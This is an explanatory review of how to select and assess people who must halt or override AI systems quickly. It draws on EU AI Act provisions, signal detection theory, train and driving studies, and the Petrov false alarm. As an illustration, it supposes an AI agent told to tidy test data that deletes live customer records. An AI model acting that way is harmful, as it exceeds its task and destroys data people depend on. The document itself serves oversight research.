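# Selecting and assessing people who must halt or override AI systems under time pressure

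## What overseers must do, and how a selection test is judged

An overseer watches an AI system while it runs and has the power to halt it or override its output. Halting a system means stopping its operation, ideally in a safe state. Overriding it means replacing or reversing a single output or action while the system keeps running. Some overseers can take days over a case, but others have only seconds or minutes. Employers hiring for these time-pressured posts want to know which candidates will stop the system when it goes wrong and leave it alone when it is working. Psychologists have built many tools for predicting this kind of performance, including attention tests, personality questionnaires, structured interviews and simulated emergencies. No study seems to have followed people chosen as AI overseers into real emergencies. The evidence comes mostly from laboratory work with automation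 and from jobs such as piloting, offshore command and security screening, and it applies to AI oversight only to the extent that the jobs are similar.

### The work and the time it allows

*Job Requirements for Future Train Drivers*, by Goerke, Maier and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center, describes the remote train operator, a job that railways may soon have to fill. The operator monitors several automated trains at once from a control centre and intervenes remotely in a single train when necessary. A train covers 28 metres a second at 100 km/h and 111 metres a second at 400 km/h, the top speed the study gives for future high-speed lines. At the higher speed, if the operator hesitates for five seconds, the train travels more than half a kilometre before anyone brakes.

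The remote supervisor of driverless vehicles is in much the same position. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) uses the job as an example of work that can be so uneventful that an ordinary person's attention will drift. The supervisor may have nothing to do for hours and then have only a few seconds to intervene.

A newer job is monitoring AI agents, programs that carry out a task over many steps on their own. How much time the overseer has depends on the arrangement. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), distinguishes a human "in the loop", who approves each action before it happens, from a human "on the loop", who reviews actions afterwards and can reverse them. In the first arrangement, the agent waits for approval, so the pressure comes from the length of the queue. In the second, the overseer has until the action's effects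 become irreversible. For example, the overseer can restore a deleted file from a backup the next day, but can't wait that long to reverse a payment or an email.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into monitoring and intervening. When selecting overseers, it helps to divide it further into four steps: noticing the fault, understanding it, deciding what to do, and acting. Suppose an agent told to tidy up a company's test data starts deleting records that customers are using. The overseer must first notice that something in the log entries is unusual, then understand that these are live records and not test copies. Next, the overseer must decide whether to halt the agent, override this one deletion or let it run, taking into account the harm an unnecessary stop would do. Finally, the overseer must find the right control, use it, and check that it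 worked.

All four steps must fit within the available time. An overseer who takes twenty of thirty seconds to notice a problem has ten left for the other three steps. A breakdown at any step can cause a miss, which means failing to halt or override a faulty system, or intervening too late. You can't tell from the outcome alone whether the overseer was inattentive, was confused, or understood the problem but was afraid to act. A false halt, which means stopping or overriding a system that was working correctly, usually starts at the second or third step.

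Which steps matter most depends on the kind of failure. Gaube and colleagues distinguish handover, in which a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence, from error detection, in which the person has to find the inadequate output and decide whether to override it. In a handover with a working alarm, the overseer can mostly rely on the alarm to detect the problem, so what matters is whether they already understand the situation. In error detection, there may be no alarm. In extreme cases, the steps merge into one. Sterz and colleagues count it as a decision even when an overseer hits the stop button by reflex because a factory robot is milliseconds from injuring a worker.

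### What EU law requires of the person

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 governs how these systems are designed, and its paragraph 4, in the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires that the system be provided to users in a form that enables overseers to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate". Point (d) is the power to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Point (e) is the power to halt the system through a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to rest in a safe state. The other three points concern understanding the system's limits, interpreting its output, and staying aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output.

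Article 26(2), on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The article does not specify how much competence is necessary or how to show it. For remote biometric identification, Article 14(5) requires two people with the necessary competence, training and authority to confirm each match separately before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for police and border work.

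Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 of the EU's AI Act applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products under the EU safety laws in Annex I. Even then, the duties will mostly not cover supervisors of trains and cars. Section B of Annex I covers railways, motor vehicles and aviation, and the amended Article 2(2), reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page, exempts AI in those products from nearly all of the Act, including Articles 14 and 26. The omnibus also moved machinery, including the typical factory robot, into Section B. The Commission must carry the design requirements, including Article 14, over into machinery law by August 2028, but Article 26 is not among the articles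 it must carry over.

These articles do not include a test of the person, and neither does Article 4, on AI literacy. The omnibus rewrote Article 4 to state expressly that providers and deployers need not guarantee any specific level of literacy in any individual.

Guidance goes a little further. AESIA recommends that the system have a "forced error" mode, which produces wrong outputs on purpose in a test environment. In its example, software for an insulin pump proposes an unsuitable dose, and the doctor has to spot it, mark it as wrong and enter the right one. The deployer then analyses the responses to evaluate people's ability to monitor the system. This use of a planted fault, an error introduced to see whether the overseer catches it, is the nearest thing to an official test of overseers in the guidance. But the guide has no legal force and sets no pass mark, and AESIA presents the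 method as part of system testing and training and does not mention hiring.

A European standard on human oversight is still in draft. *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a listing by DIN, the German standards body, gives 7 October 2026 as the end of the draft's public enquiry. The scope DIN publishes covers terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance, mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, and does not mention selecting overseers. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) address the earlier question of which systems count as high-risk. The omnibus also provides for Commission guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26, and advice on choosing overseers would fit there. For now, an employer who wants to demonstrate "necessary competence" has to look elsewhere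 for criteria.

### Which conditions belong to the person

To work out what the yardstick should measure, Sterz and colleagues start from the aim of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk, and ask when a person can reliably achieve it. They give four conditions: an action that would avert the risk must exist, and the person must be able to take it, know that the risk is there and which action would avert it, and want to take it. An overseer is effective if and only if all four conditions hold, each to the degree that the setting demands. The last column below is an inference from the influences they list for each condition.

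| Condition | What it requires | Where it mainly lies |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The overseer can change what the system does, or its effects | The system and the employer: a stop control that works, and the authority to use it |
| Epistemic access (knowledge of the relevant facts) | The overseer knows enough about the risk and the remedy | Shared: displays and explanations on one side, expertise and attention on the other |
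| Self-control | The overseer can choose a course and follow it through | The person, though exhaustion or a badly designed job can remove it |
| Fitting intentions | The overseer wants to reduce the risk, with due regard for other interests | The person, unless the employer sets duties that conflict |

All four conditions are necessary, so strength in one does not make up for the absence of another. Even an alert overseer cannot halt a system with a stop button that does nothing, which Sterz and colleagues call a "pseudo-option". Selection can therefore improve roughly two and a half of the four conditions. Time pressure also affects the rest. A few seconds may be too short to learn the relevant facts, and if the chance to override lasts a split second, the overseer loses causal power too.

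The paper discusses six individual factors: training, domain expertise, conscientiousness, exhaustion, motivation and automation bias. An employer can hope to measure expertise and conscientiousness before hiring, since both last. Exhaustion varies from shift to shift, so a test on the day of the interview will not detect it. The paper is conceptual, and its claim that conscientious people will keep their self-control and attention better is an argument, qualified with "arguably". It leaves much of the mapping from factors to conditions to future empirical research.

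Their comparison with the Act shows a gap that matters for selection. They read "competence, training and authority" as covering causal power and knowledge of the facts, and find little in the law that corresponds to fitting intentions. Ordinary people can lack such intentions. An overseer could formally meet Article 26(2) and still let a wrong output through because they have to file a report after every override and doubt that their explanation will satisfy anyone.

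### Job analysis and the remote train operator

Before choosing a test, personnel psychologists usually carry out a job analysis, a systematic study of a job's tasks and the qualities they require. If the job hardly exists yet, they have to ask people who know the most similar existing job. Goerke and colleagues gave 36 train drivers, all men with an average of 13.7 years of service, a written description of the remote operator's job and two videos of its future tasks. The drivers then rated 75 abilities from 1 to 7 on the Fleishman Job Analysis Survey, a standard questionnaire. The researchers counted an ability as important if its mean rating exceeded 4. They compared these ratings with those from an earlier study, in which 21 drivers assessed the job of a future high-speed train driver who stays on board.

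| Ability | Remote operator | High-speed driver |
|---|---|---|
| Dependability | 6.47 | 6.43 |
| Operational monitoring | 6.31 | 5.73 |
| Vigilance | 6.08 | none given |
| Emotional control | 5.94 | 5.76 |
| Perseverance | 5.94 | 5.86 |
| Time sharing (attending to several things at once) | 5.86 | 5.33 |
| Reaction time | 5.72 | 5.57 |
| Perceptual speed | 5.64 | 5.43 |
| Selective attention | 5.61 | 5.48 |
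| Spatial orientation | 5.61 | 4.90 |

Physical abilities fell below 4 for both jobs, and Goerke and colleagues conclude that employers could make the control-centre post fully accessible to people with disabilities. Otherwise the two profiles hardly differ.

The list is weighted towards noticing, one of the four steps. Monitoring, vigilance, time sharing, perceptual speed and selective attention all help with it. Emotional control presumably helps with deciding. Reaction time ranks seventh, though a layperson might put it first for a job with a stop button. No reasoning ability is in the top ten, which is a little surprising if the overseer has to work out what has gone wrong with a train many miles away.

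The order of the abilities is weak evidence of which matter most, because less than one point separates the first from the tenth and raters did not need any experience of the remote job. They may also have rated highly the qualities that drivers traditionally admire in other drivers. The more basic problem is that the ratings record only what experienced people believe the job needs. They don't show that people who score well on a vigilance test stop more trains in time. The ratings are also specific to trains. Someone who watches software agents reads text and judges intentions, and spatial orientation may not matter for that work.

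### How to tell whether a test works

Psychologists judge a selection test by comparing two measurements of the same people. The predictor is whatever the employer uses to choose, such as a test score, an interviewer's rating or years of experience. The criterion is the later performance that the predictor should forecast, such as the share of planted faults that an overseer catches in the first year. In the cleanest design, researchers test every applicant, withhold the scores from those who do the hiring, later measure the criterion, and correlate the two. The result is the validity coefficient, written *r*, which runs from -1 to 1. At 0 the test is useless as a forecast, and at 1 it would rank everybody perfectly.

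If *r* is 0.3, and scores and performance both follow a bell curve, an employer who hires the higher scorer of two randomly chosen candidates will get the better performer about 60 times in 100, compared with 50 by tossing a coin. The probability is ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π. If one candidate scores a standard deviation above the average (ahead of about 84 per cent of applicants) and the other a standard deviation below it, the figure rises to about 67, so the employer still turns away the better overseer about one time in three.

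The test is of little help in choosing between two people, but it is more useful across many applicants. An employer who hires only the top-scoring tenth gets a group whose average performance is about half a standard deviation above that of all applicants, though the employer cannot promise that any one of them will stop the train.

Poor reliability is one of two things that can make a correlation coefficient smaller than the real relation. A measure is reliable to the extent that it gives the same result with different items, with different raters or on a different day. Random error in either the test or the criterion lowers the observed correlation. If the test is perfectly reliable but the criterion's reliability is only 0.5, a true correlation of 0.42 shows up as 0.30. Overseers' performance is hard to measure reliably because they may face only one real emergency in a career, and how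 a person acts in one is weak evidence of how they would act in the next.

The other is range restriction, the shrinking of a correlation when researchers study only people who have already been selected. If an employer hires the top half of applicants on a test with a validity of 0.3, the correlation among those hired drops to about 0.19. The test is as good as before, but the correlation is lower because the low scorers are missing from the data. Studies of working pilots constantly run into this problem because airlines have already screened the people they hire.

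The criterion for job performance needs as much care as the test. Reaction times and supervisors' ratings are easy to collect, but neither shows whether an intervention was right. If the employer counts only the times an overseer failed to intervene when needed, someone who halts the system at the slightest sign of trouble will score best, and a test that predicts this score well will select people who do that.

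## Measuring whether a halt or override was right

A selection test can be no better than the criterion an employer checks it against. A test's validity coefficient can't be expected to exceed the square root of the criterion's reliability, so a reliability of 0.25 caps it at 0.5. A reliable criterion that measures the wrong thing does more damage, because the employer sees a high coefficient and confidently hires the wrong people.

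Overseers face too few real emergencies for their records to show reliably who is better. Suppose one overseer catches 90 per cent of faults and a colleague catches 70 per cent. After one emergency each, there is only a 27 per cent chance that the better overseer has the better record, a 7 per cent chance that the worse one does, and a 66 per cent chance that their records are the same. Emergencies also differ in difficulty, since one overseer may get a loud alarm and another a single odd line in a log.

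A successful halt also removes some of the evidence that it was right. If an overseer stops an agent that seems about to delete customers' records, nobody finds out whether it would have done so. In other cases, experts may disagree about whether there was a fault. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, give the example of fairness, which has several definitions that no system can satisfy all at once.

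### Hits, false halts and the threshold

Signal detection theory is a method of scoring yes-or-no decisions that people make on uncertain evidence. Psychologists use it mainly in experiments on sight and hearing, but *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who oversee AI. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* gives the example of a person on a foggy street who thinks they hear footsteps. The theory assumes that the brain combines the clues into a single strength of evidence, which varies even when the situation is the same. The evidence is stronger on average when somebody is there, but an empty street sometimes produces strong evidence too. The person therefore needs a threshold, and says "yes" when the evidence exceeds it.

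For an overseer, the thing to detect is a fault, and "yes" means halting or overriding. Two rates then describe the overseer's record. The hit rate, *H*, is the share of faulty cases in which the overseer intervenes. The false-halt rate, *F*, is the share of sound cases in which the overseer intervenes. The theory turns them into two other numbers:

- sensitivity, *d'* = z(*H*) − z(*F*)
- threshold, *c* = −0.5[z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

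The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve, so that z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Sensitivity is the distance between the average evidence from faulty cases and the average evidence from sound ones. If it is zero, the overseer cannot tell faulty cases from sound ones. The threshold, *c*, is zero when it lies midway between the two averages. A positive *c* means the overseer wants strong evidence before intervening, and a negative *c* means they intervene readily. The formulas assume that both kinds of evidence follow bell curves of equal width.

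Wixted (2026), in an encyclopedia article also called *Signal Detection Theory*, shows how simple accuracy can mislead. Two people try to recognise faces they saw earlier among an equal number of new ones. The first recognises 84 per cent of the old faces and wrongly accepts 16 per cent of the new ones. The second recognises 98 per cent of the old faces but wrongly accepts half of the new ones. Their accuracy is 84 and 74 per cent, which wrongly suggests that the first person has the better memory. *d'* is about 2 for both, meaning they can tell old faces from new equally well. The second person is less accurate because they say "yes" more readily.

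Wixted also warns against testing only one kind of case, since a person with no memory could get full marks by saying "yes" to every face if the test included only faces they had seen before. A test for overseers therefore needs cases where the AI is right as well as cases where it is wrong.

### A worked example, and where to set the threshold

Suppose an overseer reviews 10,000 actions by an AI agent, of which 1 per cent are faulty. The overseer's hit rate is 0.90 and the false-halt rate is 0.05, which gives a *d'* of 2.93 and a *c* of 0.18. The overseer stops 90 of the 100 faulty actions and 495 of the 9,900 sound ones. Only 90 of the 585 halts, about 15 per cent, are therefore right. This figure is low because faults are rare, and it does not mean that the overseer is careless.

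Accuracy would be a poor criterion here. This overseer makes the right decision in 9,495 cases, or 95 per cent, but would score lower than someone who never halts anything, who would be right 99 per cent of the time.

Whether 495 false halts are too many depends on what they cost. Landy derives the best threshold from the base rate, which is how common faults are, and from the value of each outcome. In an overseer's terms, the derivation starts from a ratio:

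β = (share of sound cases ÷ share of faulty cases) × (cost of a false halt ÷ cost of a miss)

The overseer should intervene when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a faulty case as from a sound one. On the scale used above, the best *c* is then ln(β) ÷ *d'*. The table applies this to overseers who all have a sensitivity of 2.93 and differ only in threshold.

| Threshold *c* | Faults stopped (of 100) | False halts (of 9,900) | Share of halts that are right | Best if one miss costs as much as |
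|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93 | 710 | 12% | 99 false halts |
| 0.18 | 90 | 495 | 15% | 58 false halts |
| 1.57 | 46 | 12 | 79% | 1 false halt |

An employer can't judge an overseer's record without first deciding how much worse a miss is than a false halt. If a miss is no worse, the best overseer lets more than half of the faults through. But if a miss could kill someone and a false halt delays a train by two minutes, even 710 false halts may be too few.

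The threshold for intervening should be higher when faults are rare and lower when missing one would do great harm. Landy describes airport baggage screeners as facing both conditions, since almost no bags contain a bomb but missing one could destroy a plane. He adds that people seem poor at finding the best threshold when one kind of case is much more common than the other. A test in which half the cases are faulty saves time, but candidates will sensibly intervene more readily in it than they would at work, so their threshold in the test is a weak guide to their threshold on the job. Sensitivity should carry over better, though an hour's test doesn't reproduce the boredom of a long shift.

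Sensitivity and threshold also seem to depend on different things. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people in Britain whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words, with or without help from a simulated AI that was right 70 per cent of the time. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the versions of the task, but participants who saw a recommendation from the AI needed less evidence to accept a theme than those with no AI (their thresholds were 0.19 to 0.34 lower). Participants with more knowledge of the task had higher sensitivity, but knowledge had no detectable effect on the threshold. If this holds for oversight, an employer who selects for knowledge will get people who are better at telling good outputs from bad, but will still have to manage how readily they act. This reading is tentative because the participants were lay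 people solving word puzzles, each had only 20 trials, and a hit meant finding a theme rather than catching an error by the AI.

Wixted notes that instructions and incentives can influence where people set their threshold. This gives employers a reason to select mainly for sensitivity and use training and rules to adjust the threshold, as long as they check that it moves.

### Adding a deadline

The formulas so far do not account for timing. A halt that comes too late is a miss, so the hit rate should count only the faults that the overseer stops in time. If a third of the 90 correct halts in the example come too late, *H* drops from 0.90 to 0.60. *F* stays at 0.05, because halting a sound system is wrong however quickly it happens. Sensitivity falls from 2.93 to 1.90, and only 60 of the 585 halts, about 10 per cent, stop a fault in time.

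The overseer recognised 90 of the faults and was slow with 30, but an employer who saw only the lower *d'* might wrongly conclude that the overseer can't recognise faults. It is therefore worth recording the time of every halt as well as whether it was right. The threshold matters too, because an overseer who waits for more evidence will make fewer mistakes but miss more deadlines. In the word-puzzle experiment, people who could explore the evidence without a recommendation kept roughly the same threshold as people with no AI, but took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for those who got only a recommendation.

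In *Evaluation of a Task Performance Resource Constraint Model*, a doctoral thesis on emergency management in the offshore oil and gas industry, Lyons (2000) used timings from training exercises to calculate how a team's probability of completing a task successfully changed over time. Assessors at the time relied on expert judgement of how emergency managers behaved and did not measure how that behaviour affected the outcome. For an AI overseer, the equivalent would be the share of faults halted within ten seconds, twenty seconds and so on, which an employer could compare with the time a particular system allows. However, Lyons acknowledges that the timings lack cognitive data, and much of an overseer's work is noticing and deciding.

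Scoring overseers against a strict deadline can also be too harsh. Gaube and colleagues assess oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. An overseer who halts an agent after it has deleted 1,000 of 50,000 records was too late to prevent all harm but still saved most of the data. When damage builds up gradually, an employer could score how much of it the overseer prevented. When damage happens all at once, as in a collision, a late halt does little more good than no halt.

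### When overriding makes things worse

An experiment on used-car prices shows what these numbers look like when people work with an AI that is usually right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) recruited 240 adults in Germany and Austria who had experience of buying or evaluating used cars, but not professionally. Each participant judged whether the asking prices in 16 listings were reasonable or too high, using photographs, specifications and a recommendation from OpenAI's language model GPT-5.1. Three independent car experts had determined the correct answers, and the researchers chose the listings so that the AI was right on exactly 75 per cent of trials.

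Four groups of 60 saw the AI's overall verdict. The first group saw nothing else, the second also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications, the third also saw a written explanation, and the fourth also saw the separate verdicts with an explanation for each.

Across all groups, participants overrode the AI on 30.5 per cent of trials. They overrode correct advice on 20.8 per cent of all trials and wrong advice on 9.7 per cent, so an override was more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one. Participants were right about 64 per cent of the time, and would have been right 75 per cent of the time if they had always followed the AI's advice.

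In signal detection terms, the hit rate (*H*) was 0.39 and the false-override rate (*F*) was 0.28, which gives a *d'* of only about 0.3. If an AI is right three times as often as it is wrong, *H* must be at least three times *F* for overrides to correct as many errors as they introduce. Here *H* was 1.4 times *F*. At the 1 per cent fault rate of the earlier example, it would have to be at least 99 times *F*.

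The comparison between the groups shows why accuracy alone is a bad criterion even when faults are common:

| Group | Accuracy | *H* (overrode wrong advice) | *F* (overrode correct advice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 61.8% | 0.44 | 0.32 |
| Separate verdicts and explanations | 66.9% | 0.35 | 0.23 |

The group with the fullest display was more accurate but caught fewer of the AI's errors, mostly because its members agreed with the AI more often. They did so partly because they took agreement between the photograph verdict and the specification verdict as a sign that the AI was right, although the researchers had arranged the listings so that agreement did not indicate this. When the two verdicts agreed, displaying them cut the share of wrong recommendations that people overrode from 37.5 to 25.0 per cent.

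For selection, the differences between participants matter most, and there were hardly any. Individual accuracy scores had a standard deviation of 11.5 percentage points, and luck alone would give about 12 over sixteen trials with a 64 per cent chance of success. In the researchers' statistical model, the variation between participants was also practically zero after allowing for car expertise, familiarity with AI and trust in automation, while the listings differed greatly in difficulty. Almost no test could predict this score if an employer used it as a criterion. The score may have hidden a real difference, though, because participants who knew more about cars were more likely to override wrong advice. We would need *H* and *F* for each person to tell whether they were better at spotting errors or just overrode more advice, right or wrong.

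The experiment differs from time-pressured oversight. Participants had no deadline, and the software made them look at each listing for at least 20 seconds. They got no feedback, and their mistakes harmed nobody. Lay participants are normal in this field. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI advice when they should, and 20 of them used novices.

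It also doesn't follow that overseers should override less. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models advice-taking with signal detection theory and finds that a tendency to accept advice helps when the AI is more accurate than the person and can hurt when it is less accurate. But the model counts correct answers, so it treats all errors as equally serious. An overseer who is less accurate than the AI overall may still be worth having if they catch the few errors that would do serious harm.

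### The Petrov case

Even a known outcome doesn't settle whether a decision was good. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command of a Soviet early-warning bunker south of Moscow. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes high political tension between the Soviet Union and the West at the time. The computer system reported that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. Petrov decided that the warning was false. According to Chatham House, the London think tank, he reported it to his superiors as a false alarm, and a different report could have led to a preliminary command readying the Soviet system for a launch order.

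Petrov's main reason for doubting the alarm, according to Physics Today, was that he expected an American attack to begin with a barrage, not five missiles. He also distrusted the satellites, and ground-based radar showed nothing unusual, though it could have confirmed an attack only some minutes later. According to an account published by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, he could not relax until about 23 minutes later, when the missiles would already have struck. RFE/RL, the American-funded broadcaster, reports that the false alarm came from a satellite that registered sunlight reflected from the tops of clouds as a launch. A program that should have filtered out such readings had failed.

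The system was at fault and Petrov overrode its output, so his decision counts as a hit. If the five missiles had been real, he could have reasoned in the same way from the same evidence, and his decision would have been just as good despite the catastrophic result. An officer who dismissed every warning out of habit would have got the same good outcome as Petrov without using any judgement. A single case can't distinguish between the two men because it doesn't show what either would do when the system is right.

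Assessing the decision itself means asking what the person knew at the time, how likely that evidence was if the system was working and if it wasn't, and how much harm each mistake would have done. Petrov's reasoning does well by this standard. But he also described "a funny feeling in my gut", and his explanations come from interviews he gave after the outcome was known. An employer who wants to judge reasoning should therefore have overseers record their reasons, even in a few words, before they learn the outcome.

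The reaction of Petrov's superiors also did little to show whether he was right. RFE/RL reports that they questioned him intensely and at first praised him, then reprimanded him over paperwork and moved him to another post. Petrov thought the false alarm had embarrassed senior officers and scientists.

### What the usual substitutes leave out

Real emergencies are too few to score, so employers use other records. No study seems to have compared the four most common records on the same group of AI overseers, so the table's entries are inferences from how each record is produced.

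| Criterion | What it captures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator score | Hits, false halts and response times, on cases with known answers | Long quiet shifts, real consequences and fear of blame |
| Supervisor rating | Everyday conduct over months | Emergencies that never came, and whatever the supervisor didn't see |
| Training grade | Knowledge of the system and its procedures | Whether the person uses that knowledge later, alone and in a hurry |
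| Accident record | Real harm | False halts, misses that happened to do no damage, and accidents prevented |

Simulator scores come closest to the data that signal detection theory requires, provided that the exercise includes cases where the system is working correctly and the score is calculated from what happened. If assessors watch and give a mark, as in the offshore exercises that Lyons studied, the score is another kind of supervisor rating. Langer and colleagues, writing on compliance testing, describe a similar approach for AI: overseers monitor a system for a set time while researchers check whether they detect problems, intervene when necessary and override accurately. They warn that such tests need a lot of expertise and money, and that results from one setting may not apply in another. The cheaper alternative is a checklist on which an auditor ticks, for example, that the overseer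 knows about automation bias, but an overseer can pass every item and still miss a fault.

Supervisor ratings are likely to be unfair to cautious overseers. A false halt is obvious because production stops, while a miss can go unnoticed until it does harm, so a supervisor may give the best marks to the person who causes the least trouble. Training grades can also mislead when they come from written exams. A written selection test may predict those grades partly because some people are good at written tests, so the correlation will overstate how well the selection test predicts halting a system. Asking overseers how much they trust the system doesn't solve the problem, because Raees and Papangelis cite recent evidence that trust ratings don't show whether people rely on AI appropriately.

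Accident records are the least informative measure, although they look the most objective. Suppose that one missed fault in fifty leads to an accident, and that 100 of 10,000 cases contain a fault. An overseer who catches 90 of the faults has an 82 per cent chance of having no accidents, and one who catches only 70 still has a 55 per cent chance. The record also depends on how reliable the system is, so someone overseeing an unreliable system will have more accidents than an equally good colleague overseeing a reliable one.

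Planting faults in normal work can provide more faulty cases with known answers, but measuring how well an overseer catches faults takes a fair number of them. With 20 planted faults, an overseer who really catches 90 per cent will score 80 per cent or lower about 13 times in 100, and one who really catches 70 per cent will score 80 per cent or higher about 24 times in 100. At a natural fault rate of 1 per cent, an overseer would have to review about 2,000 cases to see 20 faults.

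## Tests of attention, memory and reasoning

Planted faults can show how well overseers perform once they are in the job, but an employer with 200 applicants needs a quicker method. Ability tests take minutes, a computer can score them, and candidates don't need to know the AI system. Employers who use them assume that people who can hold more in mind, reason better or stay alert for longer will also catch more faults. Laboratory studies of people working with automation provide moderate evidence for this, but much weaker evidence that the tests predict how a person will handle a single emergency.

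### What the candidate does

Working memory is the ability to hold information in mind while using it. Overseers need it to compare a new log entry with what they read a minute ago. In the Corsi task, squares light up one after another on a grid and the candidate repeats the sequence, which grows by one square after each success. In an n-back task, items appear one at a time, and the candidate presses a key when the current item matches the one, say, two places earlier.

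Spatial ability is skill at picturing how objects look from another angle. In a typical test, the candidate sees two drawings of a cube with marks on its faces and decides whether they could show the same cube. Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems by reasoning. In a common test, the candidate chooses the piece that completes a pattern.

Attentional control is the ability to focus on what matters and to shift that focus when necessary. In the Flanker task, the candidate reports which way the middle arrow in a row points and ignores the arrows beside it. In the stop-signal task, the candidate presses a key to show an arrow's direction, but must hold back if the arrow turns red. Many researchers instead ask people how well they concentrate. That may work with volunteers, but job applicants have a reason to overstate their ability.

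Two further abilities are vigilance and operational monitoring. In *Flight Operation Officers*, Herzog and Stelling define vigilance as tracking information thoroughly over a long period in which action is rarely necessary. Operational monitoring is following meaningful information from several sources, such as an automated system, without having to act directly. In a vigilance test, the candidate might watch a long run of nearly identical signals and press a key when a rare different one appears. In a monitoring test, the candidate has to follow an automated process and notice when it goes wrong.

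Herzog and Stelling recommend using monitoring tasks and a multitasking test to select flight operation officers, who plan flights and support crews from the ground. The multitasking test is meant partly to measure "problem sensitivity", the ability to tell when something is going wrong. Their evidence is a job analysis in which 32 active and retired officers rated what the work requires, so it has the same limits as the train drivers' ratings of the remote operator's job.

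### The Air Force meta-analysis

The broadest evidence on people working with automation comes from the US Air Force Research Laboratory. In *An Investigation of Aptitude Requirements for Human Operators in Human-Automation Interaction*, Brady, Shermadou and colleagues (2020) examined whether jobs with autonomous systems require abilities that the military's entry tests don't measure. They first reviewed the literature and drew up a model in which stable traits influence temporary states such as stress, trust and boredom. These states influence what operators do, which in turn affects the results of their work.

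Brady and colleagues then carried out a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies. They searched ProQuest, PsycInfo and Google Scholar, and checked the reference lists of related papers. They counted a study as evidence on performance with automation only if participants interacted with an automated system or had its help during the task, so they left out results from people who steered a drone by remote control with no automation. Many of the original researchers were not interested in individual differences and had not reported correlations, so the team calculated them from other statistics or asked for the data.

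When a study reported several correlations from the same participants, the team combined them into one, so that those participants did not count several times. They then averaged across studies, giving more weight to larger samples. They used a random-effects model, which assumes that the true correlation differs from study to study. The average correlations for abilities were:

- **Performance with automation:** spatial ability 0.52, working memory 0.43, attentional control 0.33.
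- **Monitoring tasks, such as vigilance tests:** fluid intelligence 0.40, working memory 0.31, attentional control 0.28.
- **Multitasking:** fluid intelligence 0.42, working memory 0.27, attentional control 0.16.

(The paragraph on monitoring calls its criterion "multitasking", apparently by mistake, since its heading and the research question are about monitoring.)

These are respectable figures for selection tests, and higher than those for personality, where the strongest correlation with performance was 0.26. With a correlation of 0.43, an employer who picks the higher scorer of two random candidates gets the better performer about 64% of the time. But the estimates come from few studies, mostly laboratory experiments with small samples, and their findings varied.

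The result for spatial ability is the highest but may be the least relevant to supervising AI agents. Brady and colleagues link spatial ability to tasks that involve visual scanning, such as finding targets and editing a drone's route, and they suspect that it matters less in work without a visual element. Supervising an agent that handles invoices, for example, involves reading text. The figures for attentional control come from questionnaires in which people rated their own concentration, so an employer can't assume that the figures hold for job applicants, who may overrate themselves to get the job.

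Fluid intelligence is missing from the first list because the team found no studies of it, or of general mental ability, in people working with automation. This gap is unfortunate because reasoning may become more important as systems improve. Brady and colleagues expect future systems to make fewer but more complex errors, which will be harder to detect and will require operators to understand the situation better. The meta-analysis predates today's AI agents, but an agent misreading an instruction and then competently carrying out the wrong task seems a good example of such an error.

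The team also noted that hardly anyone had compared scores on monitoring or multitasking tests with performance alongside autonomous systems, so the tests that look most like the job had the least evidence behind them. The averages are also weak evidence about halting, because the studies measured performance in many ways, and a person can do well overall on a simulated drone mission while reacting slowly to the one serious fault.

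### Drivers who must take back control

Automated cars provide a more direct test, because researchers can give everyone the same emergency and see who crashes. For *Highly automated driving*, Schnebelen, Mars and colleagues (2025) recruited 118 drivers aged 20 to 60 in France. Each driver took nine tests of memory, attention, planning and hand-eye coordination, and faced one critical take-over in a simulator.

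The car drove itself at 110 km/h behind another vehicle while the driver read scrolling text on a side screen for about six minutes. Two seconds after the text stopped, the vehicle in front changed lanes and revealed a stationary car. An alert prompted the driver to take over with eight seconds before impact. Two faster cars were approaching in the left lane, and three seconds after the alert the first entered the driver's blind spot. The driver could move between the two cars, slow down and change lanes behind both, or brake to a stop.

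Of the 113 drivers analysed, 63 avoided a collision and 50 crashed. Of the 63, 41 stopped or slowed sharply before changing lanes. The researchers excluded five other participants because of technical problems or improper manoeuvres, which included losing control of the car and not responding to the alert at all. An employer would want to count a failure to respond as a miss.

Individually, the tests predicted little. On average, drivers who avoided a crash had higher Corsi scores and were slower to cancel their own responses in the stop-signal task. Neither difference would remain statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. The Corsi result is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.21, half the correlation for working memory in the Air Force meta-analysis.

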